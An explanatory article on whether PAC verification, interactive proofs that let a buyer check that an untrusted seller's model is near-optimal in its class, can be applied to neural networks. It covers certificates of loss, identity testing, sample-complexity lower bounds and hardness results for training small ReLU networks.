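# Whether PAC verification applies to neural networks

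## What PAC verification promises and the quantity it needs

PAC verification is a part of learning theory that studies how someone who receives a machine-learning model from an untrusted party can confirm, using few resources, that the model is close to the best of its kind. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard mathematical account of learning from labelled examples. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea by combining PAC learning with interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a weaker verifier that a statement is true. One of the paper's motivating cases is a company that trains a deep neural network for a client. However, the paper proves its protocols correct for other, more tractable families of functions, and these proofs don't settle whether the guarantee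 extends to neural networks.

The lecture slides *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) present the problem as a sale. A seller asks $1,000,000 for a model and claims to have trained it well on plenty of good data. The buyer tries the model and measures 80 percent accuracy on a validation set of examples held back from training. Further testing can check the 80 percent figure, but it can't show whether a more careful seller would have reached 95 percent with the same architecture, or whether the labels are so noisy that 80 percent is about the best anyone could do. Shafer proposes that the buyer compare the model to a benchmark, and the difficulty is finding one that the buyer can check without redoing the training. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) notes that most users of AI are in a similar position, because they rely on pre-trained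 models from a handful of companies and get no guarantee that the training was appropriate.

### Loss, classes and the best member

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains the basic concepts with papayas. Someone on an island wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The task distribution is the unknown probability distribution that produces the inputs and their correct labels. Here it determines how often each combination of colour and softness occurs, and how likely a papaya with that combination is to be tasty. Two papayas that look and feel the same may taste different, so a perfect prediction rule may not exist.

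A model's loss is the probability that it gives the wrong label on a random example from the task distribution. If 70 percent of the island's papayas are tasty, the rule "no papaya is tasty" has a loss of 0.7. Accuracy is one minus loss, so the model in Shafer's sale has a loss of about 0.2.

A hypothesis class is a fixed set of candidate models. For the papayas it might be all rectangles in the plane of colour and softness, where each rectangle stands for the rule "tasty inside, not tasty outside". For a neural network it might be every function that one architecture can compute as its weights vary. Write L(h) for the loss of a single model h, and L(H) for the best achievable loss of the class H, the lowest loss that any member attains. (Strictly it is the greatest lower bound, since a class can approach a value without reaching it.)

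Empirical risk minimization, the most direct way to learn, picks the member of the class with the fewest errors on a given sample. If some rectangle separates the tasty papayas in the sample from the rest, the smallest rectangle around the tasty ones makes no errors, so the method can pick it. Otherwise, the method picks a rectangle that misclassifies the fewest papayas.

Agnostic learning sets the goal for such a method when nobody knows how well the class suits the task. Shafer's lecture notes *Agnostic PAC, Uniform Convergence and the VC Dimension* (2021) describe this goal as competitive rather than absolute. The learner's error rate must come within ε of the best member's, however good or bad that member is. Suppose ε is 3 percentage points. If the best rectangle mislabels 12 percent of papayas, the learner may mislabel at most 15 percent, and if the best rectangle mislabels 40 percent,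 the limit rises to 43 percent.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how expressive a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, threshold functions on the number line give the label 1 to every number at or above some cut-off and 0 to the rest. A single number can receive either label, depending on the cut-off, but two numbers x < y cannot receive every combination, because no cut-off gives 1 to x and 0 to y. Thresholds therefore have VC dimension 1. Rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4.

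Neural networks have high VC dimensions. According to *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017), a class of networks with W weights, L layers and piecewise linear units has a VC dimension of about W·L·log W, up to constant factors. For networks with a million weights and ten layers, which are small by current standards, the VC dimension is on the order of 100 million.

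The number of labelled examples needed for agnostic learning also grows with the VC dimension d. For margin ε and failure probability δ, it is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε². With d at 100 million and ε at 0.05, that is about 40 billion examples, ignoring the constant. Practitioners train networks on far fewer because the formula covers the worst task distribution, and theirs is usually easier to learn. A verifier facing an untrusted prover has no assurance that its own distribution is easier than the worst case.

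### The definition

Goldwasser and colleagues define PAC verification for a hypothesis class H, a family of task distributions and a slack factor α of at least 1. The verifier V and the prover P each have their own access to the task distribution. Usually both draw independent random examples, though in some protocols the prover can also request the label of any input. The two exchange messages, and then V outputs either a model h or "reject". The class is α-PAC verifiable if some pair (V, P) meets two conditions for every task distribution in the family and every ε and δ above zero.

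*Completeness.* When V interacts with the honest prover P,

Prob[ h ≠ reject and L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

*Soundness.* When V interacts with any prover P′ whatever, including one with unlimited computing power,

Prob[ h ≠ reject and L(h) > α·L(H) + ε ] ≤ δ.

With α = 1, this is the full guarantee, and the model that V accepts has a loss at most ε above the best achievable in the class. A larger α weakens the guarantee. With α = 2, if the best model in the class errs 10 percent of the time, V may accept a model that errs up to 20 percent of the time, plus ε. While ε is a margin on the model's loss, δ bounds the probability that the guarantee fails because of unlucky random examples or random choices in the protocol.

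Soundness constrains what V accepts, not how the prover behaves. A prover that breaks every rule of the protocol but still provides a near-optimal model may pass without harming the buyer. A dishonest prover can also cause a rejection whenever it likes, but the buyer then gets no model rather than a bad one.

Double efficiency is a further requirement. The running times and sample counts of both V and the honest P must be polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ), and perhaps in parameters of the class such as its VC dimension. Without this limit on P, a protocol could require a proof that no real seller has the computing power to produce.

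V can trivially satisfy completeness and soundness for any learnable class by ignoring the prover, gathering its own data and learning a model itself. The definition is interesting only when V needs much less data than learning does, or data that is easier to get. Mutreja and Shafer (2026) suggest in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that such protocols could support a business that collects the data, trains the model and then proves the result to a client who has only a small independent sample.

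The strength of the guarantee also depends on the family of task distributions. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, distinguish three settings. Distribution-free verification works for every task distribution. Distribution-specific verification assumes that the inputs follow a known distribution, and its guarantee no longer holds if they don't. In testable verification, the honest prover has to succeed only when the inputs follow the known distribution, but soundness holds for every task distribution. A buyer whose data breaks the assumption may therefore reject an honest prover, but is still protected against a bad model.

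### Why the two sides of the inequality differ

The full guarantee is L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε. The left side is easy to estimate because the verifier has h and can count its mistakes on fresh labelled examples. The number of examples required depends on the desired precision and confidence, but not on the size of the class H.

The right side depends on every model in the class. Bounding L(H) from above is simple, since any member with a loss of 10 percent shows that the best achievable loss is 10 percent or less. But to accept h, the verifier needs a lower bound showing that no model in the class has a loss below about L(h) − ε. Examples of worse models don't confirm this, because a single better one would refute it. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a model with a loss of 15 percent, which could be very good or very poor compared with the rest of its class. When the class is large and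 complicated, the verifier may find it very hard to tell which.

The brute-force way to estimate the lowest loss in the class is to draw enough examples that the error rates of all members on the sample are simultaneously close to their true losses, and then take the lowest error rate. Learning theorists call this uniform convergence, and it needs as much data as learning does. If the structure of the class allows it, a prover can help by supplying a certificate of loss, which is checkable evidence that no member of the class has a loss below a stated value.

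Mutreja and Shafer proved that for every class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² labelled examples, even if the prover knows the task distribution completely. Their argument shows why the best achievable loss is hard to estimate. It uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and a task distribution that draws from them uniformly. In one case, the labels are fair coin flips, so every model has a loss of 1/2. In the other, each input's label is slightly biased towards 0 or 1. Some member of the class matches all the biases, so the best achievable loss falls to 1/2 − ε. A verifier that cannot tell the two cases apart cannot know whether a model that guesses at random is the best available. An input that appears only once in the sample doesn't help distinguish them, because the direction of its bias is unknown. The verifier needs inputs that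 appear more than once, and these are rare until the sample reaches about √d examples.

For the network class above, with d at 100 million and ε at 0.05, this lower limit is about 4 million examples, again without the constant. That is one ten-thousandth of the 40 billion for learning, but still a lot for a party that buys a model because it has little data. Verification may need more examples than this, since the theorem does not supply a protocol that reaches the limit for networks.

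Shafer's lecture notes start from the Bayes error, the lowest loss any predictor could reach on the task distribution. They split the gap between a model's loss and the Bayes error into two parts, the gap between the model and the best member of its class and the gap between that member and the Bayes error. Successful PAC verification bounds only the first. A buyer could receive a valid proof that a linear classifier with 80 percent accuracy is near-optimal among linear classifiers and still overpay, because a modest neural network would have reached 95 percent. Choosing a richer class shrinks the second gap but raises the VC dimension, and with it the resources needed to verify anything about the class.

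### When an accuracy check is enough

Because loss cannot be negative, a model with loss at most ε is within ε of the best loss in any class. For example, a network with 0.5 percent error is within 0.5 percentage points of the best achievable error, whether its class has VC dimension 1 or 100 million. The verifier therefore need not consider the other models in the class.

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a protocol for the realizable case, where some member of the class makes no errors. The verifier draws on the order of 1/ε² examples, enough to put the measured error rate within ε/10 of the true loss with probability at least 9/10. It accepts if the model gets at most a fraction 0.9ε of them wrong. A model with a loss of at most 0.8ε then passes, and one with a loss above ε fails, each with probability at least 9/10. Learning in the realizable case takes at least on the order of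 d/ε examples. Since d can be arbitrarily large, learning can require arbitrarily many times more examples than verification for a fixed ε.

The assumption about the class is needed only for completeness. Soundness holds without it, because the test almost always rejects a model with a loss above ε, whatever the class. If the best achievable loss is 15 percent and ε is 1 percent, the test will still almost never accept a bad model, but it will also reject every honest prover, including one that delivers the best network in the class. The best achievable loss need not be exactly zero for the protocol to work. According to the paper, ε/2 is low enough. An honest prover that learns to within 0.3ε of the best member then has a loss of at most 0.8ε and passes.

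So the buyer has a problem when a model's error is well above the margin they can tolerate. From an accuracy of 80 percent alone, the buyer knows only that the model is between 0 and 20 points from the best in its class. Outside knowledge can narrow this range. If another network of the same architecture has already reached 99.5 percent on the same task distribution, the best achievable loss is at most 0.5 percent, and the buyer can reject the 80 percent model immediately. If nobody has done well on the task, the buyer cannot tell whether the task is hard or the seller did a poor job.

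### Correct execution and good outcome

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that it is not enough for the seller to prove that it trained the network as promised. Cryptographers have general protocols for such proofs, known as delegation of computation, by which a weak machine checks that a strong one ran a stated program on a stated input. But the seller may have used skewed or low-quality data, by design or by accident, and a proof about the computation would not reveal this. The product can also be poor even when the data and the run are flawless. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a neural network stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although much better settings exist elsewhere. They want the verifier to reject such a network "despite being the outcome of a correct computation".

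Conversely, a seller may have trained by a method other than the one in the contract and still have arrived at a near-optimal model, which PAC verification would accept. Proof of execution is evidence about where a model came from, which an auditor may want, but the buyer needs to know whether the model is near-optimal.

Shafer (2023) adds in a footnote to the dissertation *Topics in the Theory of Learning* that the delegation protocols of the time were not efficient enough for heavy machine-learning computations. Better engineering could remove that obstacle, but it would not solve the problem of the network in the local minimum.

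*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives a general protocol, for any class, in which proof of correct computation is enough. The verifier draws its own sample, of size proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², and sends it to the prover. The prover returns a model that is supposed to have an error rate on that sample within ε/2 of the lowest achieved by any member of the class. The two then run a delegation protocol to prove that claim, and the verifier accepts the model if the proof succeeds. This answers both objections, because the prover cannot skew data that the verifier drew, and a network stuck at a bad setting would fail the requirement that its error be close to the minimum.

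However, the verifier needs as much data as a learner would, 40 billion examples in the running illustration, and saves only the work of the search. An honest prover must still find a network with nearly the fewest errors on the sample and show that no other setting of the weights does much better, which ordinary training does not show.

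## Certifying the best achievable loss for threshold functions and intervals

For a few simple hypothesis classes, a prover can give the verifier the lower bound it lacks on the best achievable loss. In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, the prover sends a model, a claimed lower bound ℓ and a certificate of loss that supports ℓ. The verifier checks the certificate and then compares the model's loss with ℓ. The certificate is simplest for threshold functions.

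### Two regions that no cut-off can satisfy

Suppose a blood test gives readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 for a patient who is ill and 0 for one who is healthy. Among patients with readings below 0.5, 20 percent are ill, compared with 80 percent of the others. The best cut-off is 0.5, with a loss of 0.2. It misclassifies ill patients with low readings and healthy patients with high readings, and each group makes up 10 percent of all patients.

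The prover delivers this cut-off and points to the two groups. Group A is the ill patients with readings below 0.5, and group B is the healthy patients with readings of 0.5 or more. Any cut-off at 0.5 or higher declares everyone in A healthy, and any cut-off below 0.5 declares everyone in B ill. Every cut-off therefore misclassifies at least one whole group, so every threshold function has a loss of at least 0.1.

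The certificate is a pair of numbers a ≤ b. Region A contains the inputs below a with label 1, and region B contains the inputs at or above b with label 0. A cut-off at or above a mislabels all of A, and a cut-off below a mislabels all of B, so if each region has probability ℓ, the best achievable loss is at least ℓ.

The verifier estimates these probabilities itself by drawing its own examples and counting how many fall in each region, so it does not need to trust the prover about them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 22,000 examples are enough to estimate both probabilities to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. If about 2,200 fall in each region, the verifier can conclude that no cut-off has a loss below 0.09.

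This is well short of the true value of 0.2, and no other choice of a and b does better here. Raising a above 0.5 makes A heavier, but b has to rise too, which makes B lighter. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some pair always certifies at least half of the best achievable loss if no single input has positive probability. For example, the best cut-off t might make errors of weight 0.15 on its left and 0.05 on its right. If a moves left from t until A weighs 0.10, the stretch between a and t contains label-1 inputs of weight 0.05. It must also contain label-0 inputs of at least the same weight, because otherwise a would be a better cut-off than t. So B can expand into this stretch until it also weighs 0.10.

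On other task distributions, the certificate is exact. If everyone with a reading below 0.5 is ill and everyone else is healthy, each of the two regions has weight 0.5. The best achievable loss is also 0.5, which a threshold function reaches by declaring everyone ill. The verifier can't tell from ℓ alone whether the best achievable loss is ℓ or 2ℓ, so it has to accept models with a loss of up to about 2ℓ to avoid rejecting honest provers. In this example, it would accept the cut-off 0.5, which is wrong about every patient. The protocol therefore achieves PAC verification only with a slack factor of α = 2.

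It also doesn't reduce the number of examples the verifier needs, because checking the weights of the two regions takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, the same as learning a single threshold.

### Many thresholds and the identity test

The saving comes when a model has many cut-offs. Suppose there are d clinics with different blood tests, and a model consists of one cut-off for each clinic. This class has VC dimension d. The certificate contains two regions for each clinic, with a claimed weight of ℓᵢ for each region at clinic i. If these weights are correct, any cut-off at clinic i makes errors of weight at least ℓᵢ. No patient belongs to two clinics, so the best achievable loss is at least the sum of the ℓᵢ.

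The prover has already stated all 2d weights, so the verifier only needs to check whether they are right. Statisticians call this identity testing, which means deciding from random examples whether an unknown distribution matches a fully specified one. If the verifier instead estimated the weights itself, closely enough to get their sum right to within ε, it would need on the order of d/ε² examples, as many as for learning.

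Identity testing needs fewer examples than estimation because it can use coincidences, which are pairs of examples that land in the same cell. Suppose n cells are claimed to have equal probability. If the claim is true, two random examples land in the same cell with probability 1/n. If half of the cells actually have 20 percent more than their share and the other half 20 percent less, this probability rises by 4 percent. A sample of m examples contains about m²/2 pairs, so coincidences begin to appear when m reaches about √n, long before most cells have received an example.

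With d clinics, there are 2d + 1 cells, two for each clinic and one for all remaining patients. Goldwasser and colleagues' verifier needs on the order of √d·log(d)/ε⁶ examples to test them. Because of the sixth power, the verifier needs fewer examples than a learner at ε = 0.1 only if d exceeds about 60 billion, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues believed that a better tester would reduce ε⁶ to ε².

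The honest prover needs even more examples. The tester is guaranteed to accept, up to the usual failure probability, only when the stated weights are almost exactly right. Measuring them that precisely takes on the order of d³/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors, compared with d/ε² for a learner.

The verifier's saving depends on the prover, not just on the slack factor of 2. Goldwasser and colleagues show that learning with the same slack but no prover still takes on the order of d/log d examples, as does estimating the best achievable loss without a certificate. In their hard case, that loss is proportional to the number of clinics that have any ill patients with low readings. This number is hard to estimate from a small sample because most of these clinics have not appeared in it yet. A certificate lists the clinics, so the verifier only has to test the list.

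### A table for unions of intervals

In the journal version of their paper from July 2026, Mutreja and Shafer achieve the full guarantee, with α = 1, for a related class. Each member of the class is a union of d intervals between 0 and 1, and it labels inputs 1 if they fall inside any of its intervals and 0 otherwise. The prover sends a compressed description of the task distribution instead of a lower bound, and the verifier works out the best member from that description. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the protocol runs as follows.

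1. The prover divides the range from 0 to 1 into 12d/ε = 12,000 cells, each containing the same number of its examples. It sends a table with the boundaries of every cell and the probability of each label there.
2. The verifier checks that the two probabilities for every cell add up to 1/12,000.
3. The verifier draws its own examples, notes the cell and label of each, and runs an identity test against the table. If the test fails, it rejects.
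4. The verifier computes which union of 100 intervals has the lowest loss according to the table, and outputs it. Dynamic programming makes this computation fast.

The table doesn't record where inside a cell each label occurs. This matters only in cells containing an interval endpoint, since a model gives all inputs in any other cell the same label. A union of 100 intervals has 200 endpoints, so at most 200 of the 12,000 cells are affected, and their total weight is at most 1/60, or ε/6. Even with the discrepancies that the identity test may miss, the loss computed from the table is within ε/2 of the true loss for every member at once. The member with the lowest computed loss is therefore within ε of the best achievable loss.

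The verifier needs on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples. This is the square root of the number of cells, √(d/ε), multiplied by 1/ε² for precision, and both factors come from the identity test. In the example, the verifier needs about 3,200 examples, compared with 20,000 for learning, since the class has VC dimension 2d. Both figures ignore constants. The honest prover needs on the order of d²/ε⁴ examples, or 100 million. The protocol therefore suits a market in which the seller has far more data than the buyer, and more than it needs to train the model.

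### Testing against a bounded class of distinguishers

The identity test in this protocol is stricter than necessary. Suppose the table slightly overstates the probability of label 1 in every odd-numbered cell and slightly understates it in every even-numbered one. The total discrepancy over 12,000 cells may be large enough for the test to reject the table. But the errors cancel within any long interval, so the loss of a union of 100 intervals hardly changes.

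Bun and colleagues base verification on a test that can ignore such discrepancies. They take a class F of functions with values 0 and 1, which they call distinguishers, and define the fooling distance between two distributions P and Q as the largest difference that any of them detects:

dist_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of | Prob_P[f = 1] − Prob_Q[f = 1] |.

If F contains every function, fooling distance is the total variation distance, the usual measure in identity testing. No finite sample is enough to test total variation distance on continuous inputs without further assumptions. For a class of VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² examples are always enough to test fooling distance, and some classes need far fewer.

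In Bun and colleagues' protocol, the prover sends an explicit description D′ of the task distribution, together with the model that has the lowest loss on D′. The verifier confirms by computation alone that no member of the class does better on D′. It then tests D′ against fresh examples, using the models' errors as distinguishers. The distinguisher for a model f equals 1 when f mislabels an example, so the probability of a 1 is the loss of f. If the fooling distance between D′ and the true distribution is at most ε/2, every model's loss on D′ is within ε/2 of its true loss, and the true loss of the prover's model is within ε of the best achievable in the class.

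Bun and colleagues also show how to build this test from one that uses members of the class as distinguishers, with about twice as many examples plus a term of order 1/ε². Other researchers had already designed a test that uses class members this way for unions of intervals. Building on that test reduces the number of examples the verifier needs to the order of √d/ε², or 1,000 in the case above.

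This result covers only the number of examples the verifier needs. Bun and colleagues assume that the honest prover knows the whole task distribution, and they ignore its computing time and the length of its message, though they suspect that efficient versions exist for intervals. They also give a protocol for unions of k disjoint rectangles in n dimensions, where the number of examples the verifier needs grows roughly as k^(6/7), more slowly than the number needed for learning. However, that number also depends on a power of 1/ε, and the bound on the exponent is proportional to n²·2^(2^(n+1)). This expression is already 1,024 in two dimensions, and it would be vastly larger for a small colour photograph, which has thousands of dimensions.

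### What every verifier has to pay

For intervals, √d/ε² is also optimal up to constants, because Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound applies to every class. They prove the bound by showing that any verification protocol could be used to solve a difficult problem, distinguishing coin-flip labels from slightly biased ones.

A tester can use the protocol to decide whether the labels on its examples are coin flips or are biased so that the best member of the class has a loss of 1/2 − 4ε. The tester runs both sides, giving the real examples to the verifier and simulating the honest prover with coin-flip labels it generates itself. If the real labels are coin flips, this is an ordinary honest run, and any model the verifier outputs has a loss of 1/2. If the real labels are biased, the simulated prover has the wrong data, but soundness holds against every prover, so the verifier must either reject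 or output a model with a loss of at most 1/2 − 3ε. The tester can then tell which case holds by measuring the model's loss with fewer than 3/ε² extra examples.

Paninski proved earlier that distinguishing the two cases takes at least about √d/ε² examples, so the verifier needs at least about that many. This holds even if the prover is all-knowing, because the tester knows the coin-flip distribution completely and can simulate such a prover. For a failure probability of 1/3, Mutreja and Shafer prove an explicit minimum of (0.005·√d − 3)/ε². This minimum counts complete labelled examples. A verifier with plenty of unlabelled inputs can get by with fewer labels of its own if it has the prover label those inputs and hides among them some whose labels it already knows.

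For some classes, verification takes more than about √d examples. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class on roughly d² inputs from randomly chosen functions, each of which labels exactly half of the inputs 0. In the hard case, the correct label is always 1 and some inputs are more common than others. Every function in the class is wrong on the inputs it labels 0, so the best function is the one for which those inputs are least common overall. A verifier can't confirm the prover's choice without learning a good deal about how common the d² inputs are, which takes on the order of d examples. The VC dimension of the class is at most about d·log d, so learning takes only a logarithmic factor more examples than verifying.

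This result covers proper verification, in which the verifier must output a member of the class. If it could output any function, it could output "always 1" in the hard case and make no errors. The result also rules out an efficient identity test for this class, because Bun and colleagues' reduction would turn such a test into an efficient verifier.

Neither result shows which case applies to neural networks. If network classes resemble unions of intervals, a verifier could need only about √d/ε² examples. If they resemble the random class, proper verification would require nearly as many examples as learning.

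### A network with 10 million weights

Applying the general lower bound to networks requires knowing their VC dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* proves an upper bound of order W·L·log W for every architecture with W weights and L layers. The matching lower bound, proportional to W·L·log(W/L), holds for some architectures but not necessarily for all. Both bounds cover networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

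For a network with 10 million weights and 20 layers, d = W·L·log₂(W/L) is about 3.8 billion, and its square root is about 62,000. At ε = 0.01, verification at √d/ε² would take roughly 600 million examples, while learning at d/ε² would take about 38 trillion. These figures leave out unspecified constants, which matter a lot here.

The proof of the lower bound on the VC dimension contains an explicit network. Its input specifies one of n stored numbers and one of that number's m binary digits, and the network outputs the digit. The stored numbers are weights, so changing them can produce any pattern of m·n labels. The network extracts the digits in blocks, using five layers per block. With three blocks of 14 digits, it has 18 layers. With 10 million weights, it can store about 8.77 million numbers of 42 digits each, so its VC dimension is at least 368 million. Putting this into Mutreja and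 Shafer's explicit formula gives a proven minimum of about 930,000 examples at ε = 0.01. This is far less than 600 million, but still about fifty times the 18,444 examples required to check one model's accuracy to within 0.01.

The construction also depends on weights of unlimited precision. Ordinary 32-bit weights can't store 42 significant binary digits. A network with ten million of these weights has at most 2^320,000,000 possible settings. A class needs at least 2^d members to label d inputs in every possible way, so the network's VC dimension is at most 320 million. Setting d to this bound lowers √d/ε² from 600 million to about 180 million, again without the constant.

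All these numbers are for the worst-case task distribution, which here could consist of requests for single digits of stored numbers, with almost random labels. No buyer of an image classifier expects such data. A verifier that could assume its inputs were ordinary photographs might need far fewer examples, but we can't calculate how many from the VC dimension, because it doesn't depend on the input distribution.

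### When the input distribution is known

Bun and colleagues prove a lower bound that does take the input distribution into account. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on typical inputs. When m inputs are drawn and labeled by coin flips, the class scores 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of labels that its best-fitting member matches. The Rademacher complexity at m is the average score over many such draws. A class that can always fit all m labels has complexity 1, and a class whose best member typically matches 52 percent has complexity 0.04.

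The theorem concerns testable verification, where completeness depends on the known input distribution but soundness does not. If the complexity at m is above 4ε and m is at least C/ε⁴ for some constant C, the verifier needs on the order of √m examples. The proof splits m typical inputs at random into two halves. Some member of the class noticeably distinguishes the halves. But someone who draws far fewer than √m examples from one half will probably see no repeats, and so can't tell them from fresh inputs.

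Ordinary image networks can fit random labels on 50,000 training images, so their complexity at m = 50,000 is close to 1. Even if the theorem applied in full, it would require only about √50,000 ≈ 224 examples, up to a constant, which is far fewer than a careful accuracy check takes.

The theorem doesn't apply here. Its condition on complexity is met for any ε below 0.25, because 1 is then greater than 4ε. But at ε = 0.01, 1/ε⁴ is 100 million, so 50,000 images are far too few unless C is tiny. C is not tiny, and a larger margin doesn't help, because one step of the proof requires 10/√m to be at most ε/32. So m must be at least 102,400/ε², which is more than 50,000 for every ε below 1. As the proof stands, the fact that networks can memorize 50,000 images doesn't imply any minimum for the verifier.

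Applying the theorem at ε = 0.01 requires knowing that the network class can agree with at least 52 percent of random labels on a billion or more typical inputs. Experiments with 50,000 images don't show whether a class can do this. If it can, the minimum number of examples is on the order of √m for m inputs, or about 32,000 for a billion.

So for realistic inputs, the known lower bounds don't rule out a verifier that could check whether a network is near-optimal using a modest number of examples. The verifier would need a certificate to check, and none is known yet.

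### What a certificate for networks would have to contain

The threshold certificate works because no threshold function labels a low number 1 and a higher number 0. Every threshold function therefore makes errors on data with 1s in one region and 0s in a higher region. A network class that can fit arbitrary labels on 50,000 images has no such conflict among those images, so no labelling of them can prove that the best achievable loss is above zero. A certificate based on conflicts between different inputs would need a collection of labelled inputs too large for the class to fit. It would also need a proof that no setting of the weights fits that collection much better than the delivered model does.

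Conflicts at a single input are easier to find. If the same scan is sometimes labelled 1 and sometimes 0, every function errs on one of the two labels. But such conflicts only give a lower bound on the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any predictor can achieve, whatever its architecture. If the labels have little noise, this bound is close to zero, so it can't show whether a network with 20 percent error is the best in its class.

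A table like the one for intervals would need cells on which most networks in the class are constant. This is easy on a line, because a union of d intervals changes its label at most 2d times. But the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so dividing the range of each value in half creates 2^3,072 cells. An identity test on that many cells would need on the order of 2^1,536 examples in the worst case.

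Bun and colleagues' protocol avoids cells because it works with any description D′ that is close to the task distribution in fooling distance. A very large dataset or a generative model could in principle serve as D′. The verifier would then have to confirm that no network has a lower loss on D′ than the delivered one. Dynamic programming does this quickly for intervals, but for networks it means training to a proven optimum. The verifier would also have to run the identity test with networks as distinguishers, and the general method for this test goes through every member of the class and uses as many examples as learning does.

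Bun and colleagues prove an identity that shows why a shortcut for the test is hard to find. If real inputs, labeled 1, are mixed with an equal number of inputs from the description, labeled 0, the lowest loss the class can achieve in telling them apart is (1 − dist_F)/2. To confirm that the fooling distance is at most 0.02, the verifier must therefore confirm that no network in the class can separate the two with a loss below 0.49. The verifier still has to confirm a lower bound on the best achievable loss of a network class, but for a different task.

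## Finding the best small ReLU network as an honest prover

A protocol for neural networks needs a certificate that the verifier can check and an honest prover that can find a near-optimal network. In a doubly efficient protocol, the prover must find that network in polynomial time. Theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions, this is impossible for several classes of very small networks, so those classes have no doubly efficient protocol, whatever form the certificate takes.

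### One party in both roles

Suppose some class of networks has a doubly efficient protocol, with verifier V and honest prover P. Someone who has data but no prover can use the protocol to learn.

1. Draw one set of random examples for V and another for P.
2. Run both programs on the same computer and pass the messages between them.
3. Output the model that V accepts.

Since P follows the protocol, completeness guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, V accepts a model h with L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε. P and V both run in polynomial time, so the combined program is an efficient agnostic learner with slack α. A class with no such learner therefore has no doubly efficient protocol. The argument doesn't use soundness, so the same limit applies even if the verifier trusts the prover completely.

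The combined learner needs whatever access to data V and P had. This matters for parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset of the input are 1. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn parities from random examples with noisy labels. But an algorithm that can request the label of any input can find the best parity efficiently, and a prover with this power can help a verifier that sees only random examples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* concludes that the hardness of noisy parities might not matter for PAC verification. The reduction rules out a protocol only if the class is hard to learn with the same kind of data access the prover has.

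The time limit on P is also essential, since a prover with unlimited computing power could simply try every network.

Finally, the result depends on whether V must output a member of the class (proper verification) or may output any function that can be evaluated efficiently (improper learning). Hardness of proper learning is enough to rule out a protocol if the contract specifies an architecture, but if the buyer would accept any good predictor, ruling one out requires hardness of improper learning.

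The lower bound that V needs is also closely tied to learning. According to *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026), for randomized algorithms, agnostic learning is equivalent to refutation, which means recognizing random labels as labels that no member of the class fits much better than chance. An algorithm that could produce such refutations without help could therefore also learn.

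### Training one or two units

Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, study networks that add and subtract the outputs of k ReLUs:

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_k·max(0, w_k·x), where each a_j is +1 or −1.

The loss here is the average squared difference between the output and the label. Finding the weights with the lowest loss on a given training set is NP-hard even for a single ReLU. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Blum and Rivest proved a similar result in 1989 for networks of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. Some later papers also credit them with the ReLU result, but Goel and colleagues could not see how to derive it from the threshold result.

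The hard part is deciding which units should be active on which examples. If a single ReLU fits every label exactly, linear programming can find it quickly, because an example with a positive label y requires w·x = y and an example with label 0 requires w·x ≤ 0. With two ReLUs, a positive label may come from either unit or both, and the problem is NP-hard even if some network fits every label. Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that tries every combination of active and inactive units and solves the remaining convex problem for each. For two units and 100 examples, that means up to 2^202 cases, or more than 10^60.

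They also give an algorithm for the case where all inputs and weight vectors have length at most 1. It takes time 2^O(k⁵/ε²), multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the data, where ε is the margin. For a single ReLU, no proper learner can avoid the 1/ε² in the exponent if finding dense subgraphs, even approximately, takes exponential time. For two or more ReLUs, proper learning takes time exponential in 1/ε even when a perfect fit exists, under a standard conjecture called the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis. Double efficiency requires a running time polynomial in 1/ε, so under either assumption, no doubly efficient protocol can require its verifier to output a network from the corresponding class.

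These results don't rule out coarse margins, because for fixed k and ε the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs. But the factor that depends on k and ε grows quickly. Its exponent contains k⁵/ε², which is already 10 million with ten units and ε = 0.1.

A buyer who wants the smallest adequate architecture has a similar problem, because *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the minimum number of neurons for a given task is also NP-hard.

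### A single neuron with arbitrary labels

These results don't apply to a verifier that allows the hypothesis to be any function. For one ReLU in the setting above, an improper learner needs time 2^O(1/ε) instead of 2^O(1/ε²). At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps instead of 10^30.

Researchers probably can't use NP-hardness to show that improper learning is hard. A standard NP-hardness proof would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Researchers therefore either assume that some problem is hard on random instances or consider only certain kinds of algorithms.

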